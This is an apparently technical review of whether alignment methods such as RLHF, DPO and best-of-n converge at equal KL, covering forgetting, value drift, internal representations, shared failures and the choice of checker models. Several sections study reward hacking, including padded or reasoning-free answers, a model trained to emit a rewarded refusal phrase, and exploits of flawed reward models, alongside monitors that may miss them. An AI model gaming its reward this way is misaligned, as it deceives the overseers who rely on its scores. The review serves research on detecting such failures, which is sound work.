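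The best evidence that KL is enough comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, trying many settings of both methods for each task. On unrelated benchmarks, the GRPO models kept nearly all their old scores, while the supervised models lost more as they got better at the new task.

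To find out what determines the loss, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version small enough to train hundreds of times. A small image classifier first learned to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. A label now counted as correct if it and the digit were both even or both odd, so there were many ways to be perfectly accurate. In some supervised runs, the classifier learned to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while in others it split each group between two labels. When they plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against KL on digits, the results from all the methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variance. The same kind of curve explained 71% of the variance in their language models.

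Two more tests on the toy task support the idea that the final policy matters, not the algorithm used to reach it. In the first, a model was trained with supervision on labels drawn from π0 restricted to correct answers, which is the perfectly accurate policy with the lowest KL. This model forgot even less than the one trained with GRPO. In the second, a classifier trained to imitate an RL-trained one matched it within noise on both digits and clothing.

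Methods still differ in how much KL they need to reach a given accuracy. On the chemistry task, GRPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning with constantly refreshed samples both needed much less than supervised fine-tuning. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with π0, trained on fixed pairs and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Methods can therefore differ in forgetting at equal accuracy even if they forget the same amount at equal KL.

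But this result uses forward KL, whereas a KL budget normally limits reverse KL. The direction hardly mattered in the toy task, where reverse KL explained 93% of the variance, but it could matter more elsewhere. In the three-answer model, best-of-3 and the tilted policy both have a reverse KL of 0.315 nats, but their forward KLs are 0.53 and 0.35 respectively. If forgetting follows forward KL, training a model towards best-of-3 would cause more forgetting, although both use the same budget. The gap could be much larger for reasoning models that settle on a few shortcuts, like those discussed earlier.

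The fit for language models also leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, which is plausible, but a modest difference between algorithms could also explain some of it. Even a perfect fit would only show that two models had lost the same amount of accuracy overall, and one could have lost its coding ability while the other lost its general knowledge.

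### Why KL on new prompts may not protect old ones

The mathematics doesn't guarantee a single curve. Suppose a network answers yes or no, and its log-odds of answering yes are a + c on a new prompt and a − c on an old one, where a and c are two of its weights. Both weights start at 0, so π0 answers yes half the time on each prompt. Ordinary gradient descent on the new prompt moves the two weights equally. When each reaches 0.5, the model answers yes to the new prompt 73% of the time, at a KL of 0.11 nats, and its behaviour on the old prompt hasn't changed.

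If a second method freezes c, it has to move a to 1. Its policy on the new prompt is the same, but it also answers yes to the old prompt 73% of the time. With a = 3 and c = −2, the policy on the new prompt would still be the same, but the model would answer yes to the old one 99% of the time. So KL on the new prompt doesn't limit how much the policy changes on other prompts. Any limit has to come from how training moves the weights. Training runs that start from the same weights and take small gradient steps may move the weights in similar ways, which could be why the toy experiment produced one curve.

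A test on larger models found a much less regular pattern. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models to absorb new documents, either invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew or biomedical texts. For two of the models, they correlated the KL per token on the training documents with the loss of two old abilities, using six trained versions for each combination:

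| Model | Documents | Loss of instruction following | Loss of competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

In three of the eight cases, the models with higher KL forgot less. But with only six points, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these is. The table can't show that KL is useless as a predictor, but it does make a universal law as tight as the one in *RL's Razor* look unlikely. A curve that explains 71% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. If that were the true correlation, a sample of six points would show −0.40 or lower less than 1% of the time. The six versions may have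 covered a narrow range of KLs, which would weaken the correlation but wouldn't by itself make it negative.

The experiment included no RL, so it doesn't directly test whether RL and supervised training cause equal forgetting at equal KL. Learning facts that contradict old ones may also disrupt a model differently from learning to solve problems.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. On the news stories, fine-tuning the Qwen model cut its maths score from 49.9% to 24.5%, and with the penalty the score still fell to 27.6%. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, it fell only to 43.5%. They don't report the KL of each version, so the penalty may have failed to reduce KL, or may have reduced it without protecting the model's maths.

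The type of ability was a better guide to what the models lost. Fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction following, maths and coding, the abilities that had improved most when the developers turned the pretrained models into assistants. Across benchmarks, the earlier gain and the later loss correlated at 0.83 or more in three models and at 0.56 in the fourth. If this holds for other training methods, models with the same π0 may tend to lose the same abilities, even if their training methods and exact KL differ.

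### About 240 training runs

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared algorithms under more uniform conditions than most studies use. The roughly 240 runs used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the same school maths problems, and the same optimiser and learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning trained models to imitate the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of solutions that the models had generated.

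The comparison included SimPO, KTO (which learns from single responses labelled good or bad) and SGRPO, a version of GRPO. The general score below is an average over three benchmarks of science questions and common sense:

| Method | School maths, 1.5 billion parameters | Competition maths, same models | General score, same models | School maths, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | – | 59.3% | 75.8% |
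| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | 59.5% | not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 27.0% | 59.1% | 76.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 59.2% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% | 59.0% | 85.8% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores spread over 19.3 points on the trained task, 0.54 points on competition maths and 0.47 points on the general benchmarks. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model trains on.

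The small spreads do not show that the methods converged. Every method's general score stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's, and when training hardly affects a benchmark, the scores will be close whichever algorithm is used. Li also describes the ranking on competition maths as an inversion of the ranking on school maths, but with 5,000 problems the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, more than the entire spread.

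Li found no forgetting, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues saw heavy forgetting when they fine-tuned a similar model on maths. Shenfeld and colleagues used learning rates for supervised training that were 10 to 90 times higher than Li's, and their training solutions came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek R1. Both differences would tend to move a model further from π0, so the two results are compatible with forgetting that depends on KL. They don't confirm it, because Li didn't measure KL.

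The ranking on school maths reversed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO went from last to first. Much of this reversal came from how the models formatted their answers. The main score required a set format. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO scored 4.9 points lower and supervised fine-tuning scored 3.9 points higher, which put both between 80% and 81% and reduced the gap between them from 9.4 points to less than one.

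The order at 7 billion parameters also rests on very few independent runs. A bug had made runs with different random seeds identical. Li fixed it and repeated experiments on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, but not the largest ones. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li trained the largest models with LoRA instead of full training. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal, but Li couldn't test full training at the larger size.

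In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The other 18 variants may still differ from DPO, because the experiment could easily have missed improvements of several points. Li estimates that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point difference, but the top variant, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points without reaching significance.

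None of these comparisons matched the models by KL. The preference methods all used β = 0.1, which has a different effect in each loss, and SGRPO had no KL penalty. SimPO may have done badly in small models because it moved them too little, too far, or in the wrong direction. The study shows that popular settings of these algorithms give different results on the same problems, which is useful when choosing one, but it can't show whether the differences would remain at equal KL.

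### Political views after preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured when models' views change during training, a side effect that ordinary benchmarks miss. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

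Supervised fine-tuning did the most to shape the models' views. Later preference training usually changed them less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the preferred and rejected responses in two popular datasets mostly taking similar positions and differing in style. Some changes were still noticeable. When trained on the same dataset, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 20 points, SimPO by 27 and DPO by 1.

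They then took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had another language model write two new responses to each, one for a position and one against it. When they marked the supportive responses as preferred, support for immigration in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose by 53 points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, and didn't change under PPO. So DPO changed support least on climate change with the ordinary data, but most on immigration with the new data. These results don't suggest a fixed ranking of algorithms by how much they change the positions a model supports.

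Bhatia and colleagues ran the three algorithms on the same preference data but didn't match their KLs. When they weakened PPO's KL penalty, the model's views changed more. PPO's result of zero may therefore come from a tight KL budget, or from a reward model that gave too little weight to the position taken. They also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to its starting point, the opposite of what the loss implies for a fully trained model. This is possibly because the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β at the start of training, so a small β can also slow learning.

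Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on the KL that DPO used. If training changes the probability of some kind of answer by 0.53, the total variation distance is at least 0.53, so the KL is at least 2 × 0.53², or 0.56 nats. For SimPO's change of 0.15, the minimum is only 0.045 nats. PPO's result gives no lower bound, since changes in wording can add any amount of KL without changing the model's position.

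A KL of 0.56 nats is small for alignment training. It is less than the KL of best-of-4, and the DPO summarisation models discussed earlier had KLs of 45 nats or more. With a budget of several nats, one model could therefore easily change its political views while another kept them. Researchers would have to ask both models the questions to find out whether this had happened.

### Scores, outputs and internals

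Two models can get the same score with different outputs, as in the three-answer model. They might even each solve half of a set of problems without solving any of the same problems.

Matching outputs don't imply matching internals either. One layer of a network could rotate all its activations, and the next could rotate them back. Every output would stay the same, but a monitoring tool trained on that layer of the original model might stop working. In the example with the weights a and c, two models with different weights behaved identically on the new prompt and differed only on another prompt. Internal differences can therefore be an early sign that two models will behave differently on other prompts, but not all of them affect behaviour.

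Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared the internals of models trained with six algorithms, starting from three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. One of their tools was a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using the activations in a single layer. These are the results for Llama 3.2, taking the best layer for each model, with a conversation score out of 10 from an AI judge:

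| Method | Conversation score | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.33 | 84.4% |
| PPO | 6.23 | 84.7% |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 84.6% |
| DPO | 6.45 | 80.3% |
| GRPO | 6.36 | 94.6% |
| KTO | 6.31 | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 78.6% |

The conversation scores of all methods except ORPO, which badly damaged the model, differ by less than 0.4 points. DPO and KTO are 0.14 points apart, but their probe accuracies differ by more than 15 points. KTO also had the highest probe accuracy in the other two models. DPO lowered probe accuracy in Qwen3 but not in SmolLM3, so its effect depends on the starting model.

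Sinha and colleagues neither matched nor reported KL. PPO had a KL penalty and GRPO had none, and ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's. PPO and SimPO have almost the same probe accuracies as the starting model, which may only mean that these two runs changed the model very little. Some algorithms also trained on different versions of the data, and the probes for each algorithm may have used the same version as its training. If so, some of KTO's advantage could come from response pairs that were easier to tell apart. This is a weaker explanation for the ten-point gap between GRPO and PPO, because both trained on the same version.

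They also compared each trained model with its starting model using a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of two models with a shared set of features. They found that DPO rotated many shared features and ORPO weakened them, and they suggest that this is why preferences became harder to read. Rotating a whole layer can't have this effect by itself, because a newly trained probe would rotate with it. The features would have to move relative to one another, or the layer would have to lose information. The comparison between algorithms is also open to doubt. In Llama, the crosscoder covered layers 10 to 12 for PPO and 23 to 25 for KTO, so some of the differences may be between layers. In every run, at least 94% of the crosscoder's features had stopped responding to any input by the end of its training.

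Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internals, using Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training task. On a scale where 1 means a model represents the paragraphs the same way as the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the supervised model 0.56. The two were about equally accurate on the new task, but their KLs were not matched, and supervised training usually moved models further.

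The toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues comes closer to a comparison at equal KL. When they plotted forgetting against KL, every method followed the same curve, but when they plotted it against the change in the network's activations, each method had its own curve. Classifiers with about the same KL and the same amount of forgetting had therefore changed internally by different amounts, depending on the training method.

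## How far the methods share failures

A developer who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both fail on the same prompt. Failure overlap is how much more often this happens than it would if the two models failed independently.

### An example of failure overlap

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of prompts. But suppose both always fail on the same 6% of prompts, and each model's other failures, 4% of all prompts, are spread independently over the remaining 94%. Those other failures overlap on 0.04 × 0.04 / 0.94, or 0.17%, of prompts, so both models fail on about 6.2% in total.

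Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, relate this figure to the correlation ρ between the two models' failures. If the models fail at rates p₁ and p₂, both fail at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, 0.062 = 0.01 + ρ × 0.09, so ρ is about 0.58. When the first model fails on a prompt, the second gets it right only 38% of the time, compared with 90% if their failures were independent.

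Average scores show very little about how many failures two models share. When Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO using different random seeds, two of the runs solved 49.6% and 49.4% of the same set of school maths problems. Based on those scores alone, both runs could have failed on as few as 1% of the problems or as many as 50.4%. Two methods whose reward-KL curves coincide could likewise share few or most of their failures.

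### Do similar policies fail together?

Language models sample their answers, so a model may fail on a prompt only some of the time. Let f_A and f_B be the probabilities that two models fail on a given prompt. If the models sample independently, both fail with probability f_A × f_B. Failure overlap is therefore the covariance of f_A and f_B across prompts.

Even identical policies can have uncorrelated failures. This happens if the policy fails 10% of the time on every prompt. If it instead fails half the time on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest, it and an exact copy fail together 5% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.44. The correlation is 1 only if the policy always fails on the same 10% of prompts and never on the rest.

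When two policies are close but not identical, their closeness is weakest as evidence of shared failures if failures are rare. If the total variation distance between the policies averages t over the prompts, the rate at which both fail on the same prompt is within t of the rate for one policy and a copy of itself. But two policies could each fail on 1% of prompts, never on the same one, and still have an average distance of only 0.02. At a KL budget of 1 nat, the closeness lemma guarantees even that distance only if both methods come within 0.01% of the best attainable reward gain, assuming normally distributed rewards.

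Shared failures also do not imply similar policies. Two models can give entirely different wrong answers to the same question, and a limited KL budget can make both fail often. Suppose π0 answers a question correctly once in a million samples. A policy that uses 3.17 nats on this question, the KL of best-of-64, can be right at most 27% of the time, because a higher success rate would require more KL. If we sample independently from any two methods with that budget on the question, both will therefore be wrong at least 53% of the time, even if their wrong answers never match.

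### Shared and method-specific causes

The five methods differ in which sources of error they have in common. Their mechanisms suggest the following pattern:

| Cause of failure | Methods it should bind together | Methods it should separate |
|---|---|---|
| π0 almost never gives a good answer | All five | RLHF and repeated rejection sampling from the rest, if training gradually makes good answers more common |
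| Preference labels reward the wrong thing | All five | None |
| The reward model scores some bad answers highly | RLHF, best-of-n, rejection sampling fine-tuning, controlled decoding | DPO from the other four |
| Training prompts omit a topic | RLHF, DPO, rejection sampling fine-tuning | Best-of-n and controlled decoding from these three, if their scorers cover the topic |
| Optimisation reaches responses π0 rarely samples | RLHF and DPO | Both from best-of-n and single-round rejection sampling |
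| Extreme proxy scores get a lot of weight | RLHF and strongly steered token-by-token decoding | Both from best-of-n and rejection sampling |
| Preference pairs omit some responses | DPO and its offline variants | DPO from methods whose reward model scores those responses sensibly |
| Changed weights affect unrelated prompts | RLHF, DPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning, if their weights change in similar ways | All three from best-of-n and controlled decoding |

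DPO still shares some failures with the reward-model methods because it learns from the same labels. If annotators preferred confident answers to correct ones, DPO will learn that preference too. Controlled decoding follows the reward model less closely than best-of-n does, because its prefix scorer adds errors of its own.

Whether best-of-n and RLHF fail on the same prompts depends partly on how rare reward-model exploits are. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed under π0, and the top 0.01% of responses are bad ones that exploit a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-64 returns such a response 0.6% of the time, while the tilted policy (the optimum of KL-regularized RLHF) returns one 12% of the time at the same KL. If exploits make up the top 1% instead, these rates rise to 47% and 58%. Common exploits should therefore make both methods fail on the same prompts, while rare ones should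 mostly affect RLHF.

### Over-optimising the same proxy

Best-of-n and the tilted policy over-optimise for the same basic reason. Let u be a response's percentile by proxy reward. As n rises, the expected gold reward under best-of-n changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold reward and log u among the responses it returns. When π0 is tilted by percentile, the corresponding rate as the tilt increases is the covariance between gold reward and u. Both methods improve as long as higher proxy scores tend to accompany higher gold reward among their own responses, and get worse after that.

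*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that under such methods the gold reward can change direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. The theorem is meant to cover any bounded gold reward, which is too general. For example, if answers are correct below the 70th proxy percentile and between the 98th and 99.9th, and wrong elsewhere, best-of-n is right 72% of the time at n = 1, 20% at n = 8, 81% at n = 150 and 37% at n = 1,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-n and the tilted policy if quality rises and then falls with the proxy percentile, which is the usual picture of reward hacking. Even then, each prompt has its own turning point, so two methods whose average curves peak at the same KL may be over-optimising on different prompts.

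Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples (one plus a Poisson variable) and returns the best. For percentile rewards, its KL from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same expected reward. This difference equals the KL between the two policies, so by Pinsker's inequality their chances of failing on any prompt differ by at most six percentage points. Such prompt-by-prompt guarantees are rare, and this one doesn't extend to RLHF on raw scores, which has a different target.

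Some experiments show whether the reward model or π0 is responsible for a failure. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied best-of-n to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. They then trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and penalised candidates whose features it predicted poorly. This raised accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1%. On at least 9.6% of the problems, then, the 512 candidates included a correct answer but the reward model alone chose a wrong one. RLHF with the same reward model might well fail on many of these problems too, but Yu and colleagues tested only best-of-n.

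Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n directly with the tilted policy by fitting each method's peak gold reward as a function of the number of preference comparisons, in five combinations of proxy size and label noise. In each combination, the share of variance explained by the fits differed between the methods by at most one percentage point. But each method had its own fitted constants, so these results show only that the curves had the same form, not that they coincided or that the methods failed on the same prompts.

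Their theory identifies a cause of failure shared by every method. In their simplified model, responses have independent rewards, and labels provide information only about the responses that annotators compared. If annotators compared none of a prompt's possible responses, no method trained on the labels can improve on π0 in expectation for that prompt, so DPO and RLHF would fail to improve on the same prompts. Real models generalise from one response to another, so the divide between prompts where training can help and those where it can't would be less sharp in practice.

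### When proxy errors are very large

The heavy-tailed rewards described earlier should make RLHF and best-of-n diverge even when both use the same reward model. Raising the probability of an exploit from one in a million to one in twenty uses only 0.5 nats of KL. If the reward model scores the exploit highly enough, this is the best use of that budget. Best-of-64 uses far more KL but would return the exploit less than once in 15,000 answers.

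With such rewards, a KL budget does not limit the expected proxy reward, but Zhang and colleagues prove that under best-of-n that reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means heavier tails.

One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO after raising the size of each proxy reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This makes the tails heavier without changing the ranking of any two responses. With an ordinary KL penalty, training became unstable, and a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher gold reward (the score from a stronger reward model). The change could therefore cause new failures in RLHF without affecting best-of-n, which would have returned the same responses because their ranking was unchanged.

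Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more strongly, made training smoother. The separation therefore depends on both the reward and the form of the penalty. It may be small in practice, since common reward models rarely have such heavy tails.

### One reward model, different results

If proxy errors were the main cause of failure, a reward model that works well for best-of-n should also work well for PPO. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested this with the same starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses, and trained policies with PPO on 17 of them. The table covers 14 of those 17 and leaves out three that scored poorly on their benchmark:

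| Reward model | Number | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tülu model, with similar training prompts | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from a Tülu model, with different training prompts | 2 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The two scores average different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only within a column. The three reward models that did best with best-of-16 were the three worst for PPO. The PPO model trained with the top best-of-16 reward model scored 54.5, barely above the starting policy's 54.1. Across all 14 reward models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.54. Benchmark accuracy did predict best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 over all 113 reward models.

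Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They prove that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another.

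Low reward variance does not affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of responses. If a reward model gives a correct answer 0.51 and a wrong one 0.50, best-of-n picks the correct answer whenever it samples both, while RLHF hardly learns from the prompt. At equal average KL, RLHF would therefore keep some of π0's failures on prompts where the scores are close together, while best-of-n would correct them. It is uncertain whether low variance caused the poor PPO results in *RewardBench 2*, since Malik and colleagues attribute them to the reward model and the policy having different origins.

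### Do different methods find the same exploits?

Length is the most familiar exploit. If annotators or reward models favour longer answers, a policy trained with any of the methods can earn reward by padding its answers. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats this as a problem for all preference methods. But methods differ in how much they exploit length, and sometimes in which direction.

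*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO, length-normalised DPO, and SimPO. At their best settings, the SimPO model wrote the shortest answers, and both length-normalised methods had lower KL than DPO. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a model trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty learned to write very short answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned a positive reward. The paper attributes this to how GRPO averages its loss within each response. Padding and missing reasoning are both length exploits, but padding mostly wastes the reader's time, while missing reasoning leads to mistakes on hard problems. Two models that both exploit length could therefore fail on different prompts.

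Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, gave three RL algorithms the same obvious exploit. They trained models that answer questions about images, with a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A much larger model then judged which responses were reward hacking:

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
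|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

The ranges for GRPO and RLOO span all the model sizes tested. RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others sampled for the same prompt, was the most vulnerable to hacking overall. Methods with similar hacking rates can still fail on different prompts. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO and DAPO must have hacked on the same prompts in at least 34% of cases, because their rates add up to more than 100%, but the overlap could be as high as 67%.

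The three algorithms also learned at different speeds, with RLOO the fastest and GRPO the slowest, and Yao and colleagues didn't compare them at equal KL. If all three had trained until their models gave only the refusal phrase, the models would have failed on the same prompts, namely every one that called for another answer. The difference in rates may therefore partly reflect how far each algorithm had moved towards the same bad policy.

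The algorithms also don't rank consistently by how severely they over-optimise. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarise Reddit posts. Under Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, its win rate reached 55.8% during training but ended at 21.0%. Under DPO, at the best of several settings, it fell only from 52.3% to 49.2%. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found the opposite on dialogue, where DPO's win rate peaked and then fell while GRPO's rose throughout the range tested. The algorithm alone therefore doesn't determine when a model starts to fail, and which prompts it fails on may depend just as much on the task, the reward model and the settings.

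### Correlated errors between separately developed models

Models with different base models and training data can still make many of the same mistakes. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra each made 35 errors, 27 of them in common. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three. The correlation between their errors is about 0.75, higher than in the example of the shared blind spot. Two Qwen models had a correlation of about 0.74, so having the same developer made no visible difference.

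Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous passages or questionable labels rather than the models. Still, models can make the same errors without sharing a base model or reward model. A high correlation between the errors of an RLHF model and a DPO model would therefore not prove that the two algorithms had converged.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or architecture. Pairs of more accurate models were also more likely to agree when both were wrong, possibly because strong models no longer make the easy mistakes and their remaining errors are on questions that mislead nearly all models.

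*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests convergence through RLHF as one of several possible causes. These correlations are weak evidence for convergence because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without having learned anything in common.

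### The missing experiment

No published study seems to measure failure overlap between the five methods at equal KL. *Ultra-DPO* comes fairly close by comparing DPO with GRPO at similar KL. DPO had the higher win rate in the low-KL range, but the study compares average curves, so it doesn't show whether the two models lost on the same prompts.

A direct test would start with one base model, one set of preference labels and one reward model trained on those labels. Researchers would apply all five methods and choose settings or checkpoints with measured KLs of, say, 1, 3 and 6 nats. They would have to estimate the KL of best-of-n from the model's responses instead of the standard formula, and record each method's KL on every prompt as well as on average.

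Each model would then answer the same new prompts several times, and human judges or a much stronger model would mark the failures. Two models' joint failure rate is the product of their failure rates on each prompt, averaged over all prompts. When a model is compared with its own copy using only a few answers per prompt, the two rates should come from separate sets of answers. Otherwise, sampling luck would make the copy look more similar than it is.

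These overlaps mean little without baselines:

- the same policy sampled twice, which shows how much overlap complete convergence would produce
- the same method with a new random seed
- the same method with another reward model trained on the same labels
- the same method with labels from different people
- the same method with a different base model.

If RLHF and DPO share as many failures as two RLHF runs with different seeds, switching algorithms adds no more independence than rerunning RLHF with a new seed. Shared proxy errors matter more than differences in training if changing the reward model reduces this overlap more than changing the algorithm does. The seed baseline is necessary because even small changes in training can affect how a model fails. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that vulnerabilities were imperfectly correlated, at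 about 0.79 to 0.85, between models whose base models shared only their initial weights or only their data order.

With 2,000 prompts and one answer from each model per prompt, a 6.2% joint failure rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. That is precise enough to distinguish a large shared blind spot from independent failures, but not to detect a small difference between algorithms. To identify failures that training introduced, Yao and colleagues count failures among the prompts on which the proxy reward rates the trained model's answer above the starting model's. Applying this measure to all five methods would help separate failures that come from the proxy from those inherited from π0.

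Researchers could run part of this experiment for best-of-n and the tilted policy without any training. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses from one base model for each of 128 prompts and scored them with both proxy and gold reward models. From such a pool, one can calculate how often each method would fail on each prompt at nearly any KL up to about 8 nats. They averaged over prompts because they were studying scaling laws, but the same scores could show whether the two methods fail on the same prompts.

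### Using one model to check another

Training the checker with a different algorithm addresses only some causes of shared failure. If the checker in the 10% example keeps the shared blind spot but its other failures fall from 4% of prompts to 2%, the joint failure rate falls only from 6.2% to 6.1%. If the developer instead removes the blind spot and the checker's failures become independent, the joint rate falls to 1%, even if the checker still fails on 10% of prompts.

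Gorbett and colleagues found less benefit from diversity. They used classifiers that read the activations of 15 open-weight models from five families to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two classifiers in a pair still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, this shared error rate didn't fall. They conclude that accuracy matters more than choosing a different family.

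That conclusion depends on how common errors are. The classifiers in that experiment wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, so many shared errors would occur by chance. If two models each fail on 1% of prompts with a correlation of 0.26, they fail together on 0.27% of prompts, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. Reducing correlation can therefore matter much more for rare but serious failures than it did in that experiment.

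The best checker depends on which failure a developer is worried about. Best-of-n from π0 with a different reward model is a reasonable candidate for catching an RLHF model that exploits its reward model, since it changes both the proxy and how the policy responds to extreme scores. It also avoids side effects of changing the weights. The reward model used in training is a poor checker for such exploits because it already gives them high scores. If π0 lacks the relevant knowledge, none of the five methods is likely to help, so the checker needs a different base model or outside information.

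A checker from the same family may also be too lenient. Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or from closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference remained when the reward models were trained on the same preference data.

Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test showed that at least 2–11% of what two models agreed on was false. The actual figures were 8–37%. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are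 as consistent as if both were right.
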